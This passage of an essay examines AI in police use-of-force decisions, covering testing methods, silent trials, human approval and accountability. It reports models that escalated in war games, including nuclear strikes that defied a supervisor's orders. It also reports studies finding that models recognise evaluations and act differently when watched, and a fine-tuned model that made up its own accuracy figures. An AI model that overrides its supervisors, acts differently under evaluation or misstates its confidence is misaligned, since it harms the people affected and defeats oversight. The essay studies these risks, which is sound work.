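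Those models are long out of date, but newer ones have also escalated. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 later models with similar results, including nuclear strikes that violated a supervisor's orders. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival leaders in 21 nuclear crises. The models sometimes reduced their violence, but they never chose any of the eight actions, out of 30 available, that involved conceding something to the other side.

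Deadlines made a large difference to one of the models, GPT-5.2. Its typical peak on Payne's scale, which runs up to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, was 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so time pressure may not explain the whole change. The result is still a good reason to run police scenarios twice, once with plenty of time and once with a message that another urgent call is waiting.

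Simple instructions may reduce escalation. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment with a small model, Mistral-7B. Telling it to think about ways to calm the conflict before acting cut its average escalation score by 57%. Lowering its randomness almost to zero cut the score by 48%. They ran each version only ten times, and the simulated countries still escalated somewhat.

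Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that they didn't measure whether the countries achieved their other goals. That omission would be serious for police, because an instruction to avoid force might stop needless Taser shocks in version A of the knife scenario but leave the woman unprotected in version B. Reducing randomness has a different drawback. It makes a model repeat its most likely answer even when that answer is wrong.

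The escalation rates almost certainly don't carry over to policing, since they don't even carry over from one nuclear simulation to another. Claude Sonnet 4 reached the level of tactical nuclear use or higher in 86% of Payne's games, while the slightly newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose nuclear use in Jensen and colleagues' test. Payne's models fought a long contest that one side would win, while Jensen's models answered single questions. Gemini chose "no escalation" more often than any other model in Jensen's crises, yet it was among the least willing to cooperate on arms control.

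Police also have different reasons for choosing force than national leaders do. A leader who backs down may lose territory or invite another threat, while an officer who steps back from the doorway usually loses only time. The officer is also supposed to protect the man as well as control him.

The methods are more useful than the rates. For instance, Jensen and colleagues put different countries into otherwise identical crises. The models threatened or used nuclear weapons in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of that gap could reflect real differences in nuclear strategy, but no comparable difference would justify a similar gap between Black and white suspects in identical police scenarios.

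### Systems that recognise a test

Even a perfect score is of little use if the system behaves differently on the street. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that a model that recognises a test may behave well because it is being watched, or badly because it infers that no real person will get hurt. Its recommendations on force could therefore be milder or harsher in a test than in real use.

Models seem to distinguish tests from ordinary use. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of each of six models. Given one prompt from a test and one from ordinary use, the classifier picked out the test more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This doesn't prove that the models act on the difference, but *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments in which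 changing a model's awareness of being tested also changed its behaviour. The size and direction of the effect varied by model.

Developers can check how often a system mentions that it might be in a test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the rates of such remarks in safety tests and in ordinary use, and finds them similar for all but one kind of test. It cautions that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

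In its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute distinguishes between two reasons a system might suspect it is being tested: the task and the test environment. A scenario in which a man raises a knife might make a system suspect a test, but it would have the same suspicion if a real man raised a knife, so the test would still be a fair guide. The environment causes more trouble because a tidy paragraph followed by four options looks nothing like a real call, with its static, half-finished sentences and contradictory reports. Testers can narrow this gap by building scenarios from real radio logs and footage, and can close most of it by testing the system on live calls.

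### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the system receives live video and radio messages and logs advice that the officers never see. The system has no artificial scenario to recognise, and bad advice can't lead an officer to hurt anyone.

Suppose a department runs a silent trial over 20,000 encounters. The system recommends a Taser in 250 of them, and officers fire Tasers in 200. The two groups overlap in 120 encounters, which leaves 130 where only the system recommended a Taser and 80 where only the officers used one.

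In the 130 cases, officers did something else, and 5 people went on to make a serious attack. A single calm ending doesn't prove the advice was wrong, because even a man with a 20% chance of attacking usually won't. But 5 out of 130 is about 4%, well below the 17% needed to justify using the Taser instead of talking in the doorway example, so the system was probably recommending Tasers far too readily. Officers may have prevented some attacks by stepping back, but if so, stepping back was the less harmful option.

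In the other 80 cases, officers used the Taser, so the trial can't show what would have happened without it, and the independent panel would have to review the video. The trial also can't test the system's plan past the first point where the officers depart from it. If the system recommended moving back and the officers stepped forward, all its later advice would be for a situation it had advised against.

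If the system correctly spots a gun during a silent trial and nobody passes on the warning, an officer or bystander could die. Before the trial starts, the department should decide whether a supervisor may pass on such a warning. It should also tell the public about the trial, since the system would process footage of people who never agreed to take part. Ogbonna and colleagues suggest starting live tests with less sensitive cases, such as shoplifting. That is sensible for finding technical faults, but a department could watch thousands of shoplifting calls without learning how the system handles a call involving a knife.

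### Reviewing incidents after launch

Once officers can see the system's advice, it will affect what they do, so the results of a silent trial may no longer hold. The department should therefore record what input the system received, which software version was running, what the system recommended, when the officer saw the advice and what the officer did.

Reviewers should examine every serious incident and a random sample of the rest, including cases in which the system recommended no force. Otherwise the department could miss times when the system failed to protect someone who escaped harm only by luck.

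The log also lets reviewers rerun a case with one fact changed. If the system recommended a Taser at the doorway, they could replace "has a knife" with "might have a knife" in the radio message. If the recommendation changed, they would know the wording mattered, and they could check whether the neighbour had ever been certain.

Each software update requires new testing, because 30,000 trials of one version without a failure don't guarantee anything about the next. Testers should turn real failures into new scenarios, but keep some scenarios hidden from the developer so that nobody can train the system to pass them. The department should decide before launch which results would make it switch the system off, because after a death, the people who bought the system will have a strong incentive to call it an isolated case.

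## Dividing the decision between machine and officer

Testing can show roughly how often a system is wrong, but the harm its errors do also depends on how much of the decision the police hand over to it. If a system controls a Taser, it can shock someone by mistake, which can't happen if it only reviews the doorway case the next day.

### Four arrangements

| What the system may do | An error | Who suffers | Who should answer |
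|---|---|---|---|
| Review force afterwards | It clears a needless Taser shock, and a supervisor closes the file | The man, who gets no remedy, and perhaps the next person the officer meets | The supervisor and the department |
| Advise less force than the officer has chosen, never more | It advises talking when the man is about to stab a woman in the flat | The woman | The officer, who could have ignored the advice, and the department that supplied it |
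| Advise freely | It mistakes a phone for a gun and recommends shooting | The man | The officer who fired, the department, and the manufacturer if it hid a known fault |
| Apply force, with or without an officer's approval | It mistakes a phone for a gun and fires a Taser | The man | The department and the manufacturer, and the approving officer if there was a real chance to refuse |

A supervisor can reopen a wrongly closed file only if the person force was used on can see the system's reasons and contest them. The officer needs the same right, because they could lose their job if the system wrongly found the force excessive.

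A system allowed only to advise less force can't lead an officer to shoot needlessly. Its errors harm people the police fail to protect, as they do with VioGén, the software Spanish police use to score a woman's risk of further domestic violence. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports that officers occasionally make discreet checks on women with the lowest scores and give those with the highest an alarm button. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that current or former partners have killed at least 247 women since 2007 after VioGén assessed them. In a judicial review of 98 of these killings, 55 of the women had been scored as negligible or low risk. The deaths are a tiny fraction of all cases, but they show that advice to do less can also be dangerous.

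"Less force" also needs a definition. Injury data don't support a fixed ranking of weapons, so a system with a bad ranking could recommend a Taser as a milder alternative to a brief hold. Limiting its advice to talking, waiting, taking cover and moving back would avoid most of this problem. The system's silence is harder to deal with, because if it usually objects to excessive force, an officer who hears no objection may take that as permission to fire. The department would have to measure how often the system misses excessive force and tell its officers.

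Software that can advise officers freely may also raise false alarms. In Paul Taylor's simulator experiment, a false report of a gun more than doubled the share of officers who shot a man holding a phone. A false alert from software could have the same effect. The officer could then blame the alert, while the manufacturer could say that the officer decided to shoot.

If the machine controls the weapon, a mistaken judgment can injure someone directly unless a person stops it. Requiring an officer's approval makes a human formally responsible for the decision, but it protects the person targeted only if the officer would reject the machine's mistake.

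### When a system should refer a case

Referral means handing the decision to a human, and a system needs a rule for when to do it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive one from expected cost. (They call a referral an "escalation", which in policing usually means a rise in force.) Let q be the probability that the system's decision is right. Acting alone then has an expected cost of (1 − q) × the cost of an error, while a referral costs the human's time. The system should refer the case if

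q < 1 − (cost of a referral ÷ cost of an error)

The threshold is 75% if an error is four times as bad as a referral, and 98% if it is 50 times as bad.

During a police incident, the loss from a referral includes any harm that happens while the machine waits for an answer. Suppose an error counts as a loss of 50 units and a referral normally counts as 1, but waiting adds 10 units of expected harm to a woman in the flat. The loss from the referral rises to 11, and the confidence the machine needs to act without referral drops from 98% to 78%. The formula therefore gives the machine the most freedom in emergencies, when its evidence may be at its worst. A city that finds this unacceptable can forbid the machine from using force without approval, regardless of the formula's result, and accept that some help will come too late.

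The formula also assumes that the officer is always right. If the officer is wrong 10% of the time, the threshold falls by 10 percentage points, because a referral no longer removes all the risk. If officers approve whatever the system suggests, they repeat all its errors, and referring cases to them only wastes time.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on four tasks with records of real human decisions, such as whether a lender would approve a loan or whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic. They told each model how accurate a simple prediction rule was in that kind of case. The model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or refer the case. The researchers used these choices to estimate the accuracy at which each model would refer half its cases.

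This implicit threshold ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to more than 100% for two models, which would refer most cases even if their predictions were certain to be right. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same family as GPT-5-mini, had a threshold of 91%. Neither a model's size nor its design predicted its threshold. A police department that switched models could therefore greatly change how often officers decide, without changing its policy.

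The researchers then tried to correct the thresholds. They told the models that an error was four times as bad as a referral, let them reason for longer, or did both. The table gives the share of cases in which the model correctly chose between acting and referring.

| Model | Neither | Stated costs | More reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0% | 63.9% | 61.9% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 64.7% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 87.1% |

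Fine-tuning worked even better. After training on worked examples of the cost calculation, Qwen3.5-9B made almost no mistakes, even on a film recommendation task that was not in its training data.

That success depended on the hint. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed it, the fine-tuned model still did the arithmetic correctly but made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. When errors were penalized four times as heavily as referrals, only 48% to 68% of its choices were right. Nobody at a doorway can supply the true value of q, so fine-tuning would fix the calculation but not the harder problem of calibration. The study also used fixed, known penalties and choices between two options, and none of its tasks involved police. Newer models may have quite different thresholds, which a department would have to measure for itself.

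### Do officers rely too much on advice?

Automation bias is excessive trust in a machine's advice. VioGén is the most cited example in policing. Officers may change its score, but Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* reports that they keep it in 95% of cases. AlgorithmWatch traces the figure to a 2014 study, and Spanish officials later gave The New York Times a similar one. Eticas adds in the AI Incident Database that officers raise the score less often when they feel overworked.

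Measuring over-reliance requires knowing how often officers accept a wrong score. A 95% acceptance rate doesn't prove over-reliance, because officers should accept a score that is right. The cases of the 55 women with low scores suggest that officers do accept wrong ones, but those cases are known only because the women died. Spain announced a major overhaul of the programme in January 2025, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025).

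An experiment with Dutch police suggests the opposite. *Can explainable AI mitigate decision-making errors induced by algorithms* (Selten, 2021) tested 124 street officers on three written scenarios: a burglary, a robbery of a cash machine and a stabbing. The officers chose between two places to intercept the fleeing suspects. A mock algorithm gave some of them advice that either matched or contradicted what experienced officers would normally do.

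ALGOPOL's *New publication about the influence of (explainable) AI on police officers’ judgment* (2023), a summary of the published version of the study, reports that officers trusted the algorithm's advice only when it confirmed their own judgment, even if it came with an explanation. But they answered an online survey in their own time. Selten notes that the pressure of a real pursuit is a main cause of automation bias and that a survey can't reproduce it.

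The Dutch result is only partly reassuring. An officer who already thinks the man has a knife would accept a false weapon alert and might dismiss a correct report that he is holding a phone. Human approval would then fail when the officer and the machine make the same mistake.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested performance on a military task under time pressure. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. They then received advice attributed to an AI system or a human analyst, which was randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer.

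In the easier rounds, where people could check the aircraft against a guide, the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9% of trials. That figure seems to be a share of all trials, including those in which the advice was right, so the rate for wrong advice alone was probably higher. Cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public. They switched in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing.

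Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI may explain the cadets' caution, but concede they can't prove it. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public, so they had better reason to stick to their own answers. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, which further weakens the comparison.

The evidence so far doesn't establish how often a police officer would approve a wrong recommendation to use force. The College of Policing's *AI-assisted risk assessment* describes a planned ten-minute survey on how people in law enforcement and intelligence use such advice, with about 24 participants for each version. That would be too few to measure anything but large effects.

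### Approval within seconds

Suppose a robot at the doorway requests permission to fire its Taser, and an officer downstairs has three seconds to answer. To check the request properly, the officer would have to find the man's hand on the screen, decide what is in it, ask what the neighbour actually saw and consider whether the robot could wait. In three seconds, the officer has time only to read "weapon detected" and press a button.

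More time would not always help, because the officer may be looking at the same blurred image that the software misread. According to the complaint over the bag of Doritos in Baltimore County, human reviewers also missed the software's mistake.

The records can make a weak check look like a good one. Suppose 5 of every 100 requests to fire are wrong, and the officer refuses only one of those five. The log shows 99 approvals and one refusal, which looks like a reliable machine under human supervision, even though four people received needless shocks. Officers may become less watchful as the machine improves. Research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more errors of this kind with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied.

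Claims about rushed approval need checking too. Kahn and colleagues think early reports were probably wrong to say that operators of Lavender, an Israeli military system that suggests people to target, had only seconds to decide on each strike. They think the errors Israeli commanders were willing to accept mattered more.

People can also do harm by overruling a machine. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian. If firing had required the crew and the system to agree, the crew would not have shot the airliner down. The same rule at a doorway would prevent some needless shocks, but it would also let either the officer or the machine block force needed to save a life.

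A department can test whether approval works by planting wrong requests in training exercises and counting how many of them officers refuse. The exercises should put officers under realistic pressure, and the wrong requests should come after a long run of correct ones. If officers approve nearly all the wrong requests, the department should test and regulate the machine as though it fired without approval. Where there is time, officers should also record their own view before they see the machine's recommendation, so that it can't shape their first judgment.

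It would be unfair to give an officer three seconds to decide and then hold that officer solely responsible. In *The AI Trapdoor Lying in Wait for Workers*, Stanley (2025) compares officers who use AI-drafted reports with pilots who kept pulling the wrong lever. The pilots knew which lever to pull, but blaming them "wasn't ever going to solve the problem". Axon promised that a human operator would accept legal and moral responsibility for its Taser drone. Blaming that operator might not solve the problem either, if the company designed the screen and the police set the deadline.

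### The case against letting a machine decide

Christof Heyns, who later led the drafting of the UN's rules on assemblies, set out much of the case against autonomous police weapons in an August 2014 report to the United Nations. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) develops it further. The argument has three premises:

1. Judging proportionality requires human judgment, which a machine doesn't have.
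2. A machine's decision to harm a person offends that person's dignity, even if the decision is correct.
3. When a machine decides, nobody can properly answer for the result.

Heyns bases the premise about judgment on police having a much stronger duty than soldiers to consider each person's circumstances, including their intentions. He doubts that machines can read intentions well enough to choose a level of force. Human Rights Watch adds that no programmer can foresee every situation. It describes a test in which an AI model would have used force against someone travelling backwards in a wheelchair because it predicted that wheelchairs would move forwards, and further data only increased the model's confidence.

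In the best-known reply, *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that robots can eventually behave better than soldiers in war, though he doesn't claim they will behave perfectly. A robot has no fear or anger to cloud its judgment, and it doesn't need to protect itself. It could combine information from more sensors than a person can follow. It could also avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new facts into what they already believe. Arkin suggests that this contributed to the *Vincennes* disaster.

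Arkin's evidence of human failure is strong. In a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, about 10% of soldiers and marines reported mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to do so. The evidence that robots would do better is much weaker, since Arkin calls his own designs "very preliminary" and lists telling fighters from civilians among the unsolved problems. The wheelchair test also suggests that software can make errors very like scenario fulfilment. And a machine that feels no fear could still copy its effects if trained on officers' decisions.

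Human Rights Watch replies that a machine without fear also lacks the human reluctance to hurt people. A designer could imitate some of that reluctance with a high k, the weight on harm that police impose, or with a fixed ban on certain kinds of force. Tests could help show whether this works as well as compassion. Human Rights Watch also doubts that a machine could talk someone out of a standoff. That can be tested too, and the doubt looks weaker now that language models can hold long conversations, though doing so is very different from calming an armed man.

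Better performance could therefore rebut the premise about judgment, if "judgment" means making good decisions in unfamiliar cases. But Human Rights Watch sometimes describes judgment as inherently human. By that definition, no test result could be evidence that a machine has judgment, and the objection is really about dignity.

Human Rights Watch says that the dignity premise would stand even if machines made no mistakes, because a machine can't understand what a life is worth and treats its target as a set of data points. Heyns's report extends the point to less-lethal force, with the example of police sending unmanned systems against striking mine workers. He thought many people would see that as treating the miners as less than human.

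One reply is that a man shot by a panicking officer gets no thoughtful consideration of his life either. Another is that humans do deliberate when they write the machine's rules. Human Rights Watch objects that programmers working months earlier never consider the particular person who dies. Both sides have a point, and better performance by machines can't settle the matter. But if machines would cause half as many needless deaths as officers, a city that rejected machines on grounds of dignity would have to accept the extra deaths. No city faces that choice yet, because nobody has shown that a machine would do better.

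The dignity objection is much weaker against a system that only reviews force or advises using less of it, since a human still decides whether to hurt someone. In *Human rights and the use of autonomous weapons systems*, Heyns (2016) also allowed for machines under meaningful human control. He thought they could enhance human choice, but that the people in control should then meet higher standards. He saw no role for fully autonomous weapons in policing.

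Human Rights Watch finds obstacles to holding anyone accountable when a machine uses unlawful force. Punishing the machine makes little sense. Its operator may be unable to foresee what it will do, and a police commander is responsible for unlawful force only if he knew or should have known about it. Programmers have little control over how others use their work. American law protects some government contractors from being sued, and many victims could not afford to sue anyway. UN News' *Growing use of drones in law enforcement may violate human rights* reports that Heyns raised the same worry about accountability when he presented his findings in 2014.

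Testing weakens the claim that nobody can foresee the harm. A police chief who knows a system's error rate and how often officers use it can estimate how many needless shootings it will recommend in a year, though not who the victims will be. The contractor protections that Human Rights Watch describes concern military equipment and combat, so they may not cover a company that sells a robot to a city.

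Legislators can also decide in advance who must compensate victims, though compensation would not satisfy a family that wanted to see someone punished. Better performance would reduce the number of victims, but it would not make anyone answerable to those who remained, so accountability needs to be settled by law.

### Reasonable output and reasonable use

American law judges officers by what a reasonable officer could have done. In *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, Rane (2024) proposes a similar standard for AI systems and argues that erratic behaviour should not excuse a model or its "human handlers". In negligence law, people must take reasonable precautions against harm they can foresee. In policing, the standard could cover what the system recommends, the decision to use it, or both.

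The law should cover both whether it was reasonable to use a system and whether the system's output was reasonable, because either can fail without the other. A department might reasonably use a well-tested system that then recommends shooting a man who is plainly holding a phone, which no reasonable officer would advise. Another department might use a system in a dark stairwell when it had been tested only in daylight. If that system mistook a phone for a gun, its output may have been reasonable, since many officers would have made the same mistake in that light, but the department should not have used it there.

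The European Court of Human Rights did something similar in *McCann*, when it accepted that the soldiers had made an honest mistake but faulted the operation that had misinformed them.

The reasonable officer standard would need some changes before it could serve as a model for a machine. The test in *Graham* allows for split-second decisions, but a robot can often wait and may have better sensors. It would be fairer to compare the machine with a reasonable officer who has the same time, information and safety. Heyns's 2014 report supports this, saying that advanced technology brings "heightened responsibility" for decisions about force.

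Rane also suggests asking whether people could have understood the mistake and worked around it. This question is useful for supervision, because officers can learn to expect errors in the dark more easily than they can predict an error about a wheelchair. But it is a poor guide to what victims deserve, because a man shot when his phone is mistaken for a weapon is no better off if a human might have made the same mistake.

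A Canadian tribunal has held an airline liable for false information its chatbot gave customers. Rane notes that it did not matter whether the chatbot had made the information up, because customers could reasonably believe it. A police officer might likewise reasonably believe a false weapon alert and shoot, and *Graham* might then excuse the shooting. If the department had also tested the system properly, a harmless man could be killed even though everyone involved had acted reasonably.

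Legislators could close that gap by requiring the department to compensate people harmed by a system's errors, even if no one is proven to be at fault. The department chose the system and can insure against its mistakes, while the man at the door had no say in either. The department could then recover the money from the manufacturer if the company had concealed a defect.
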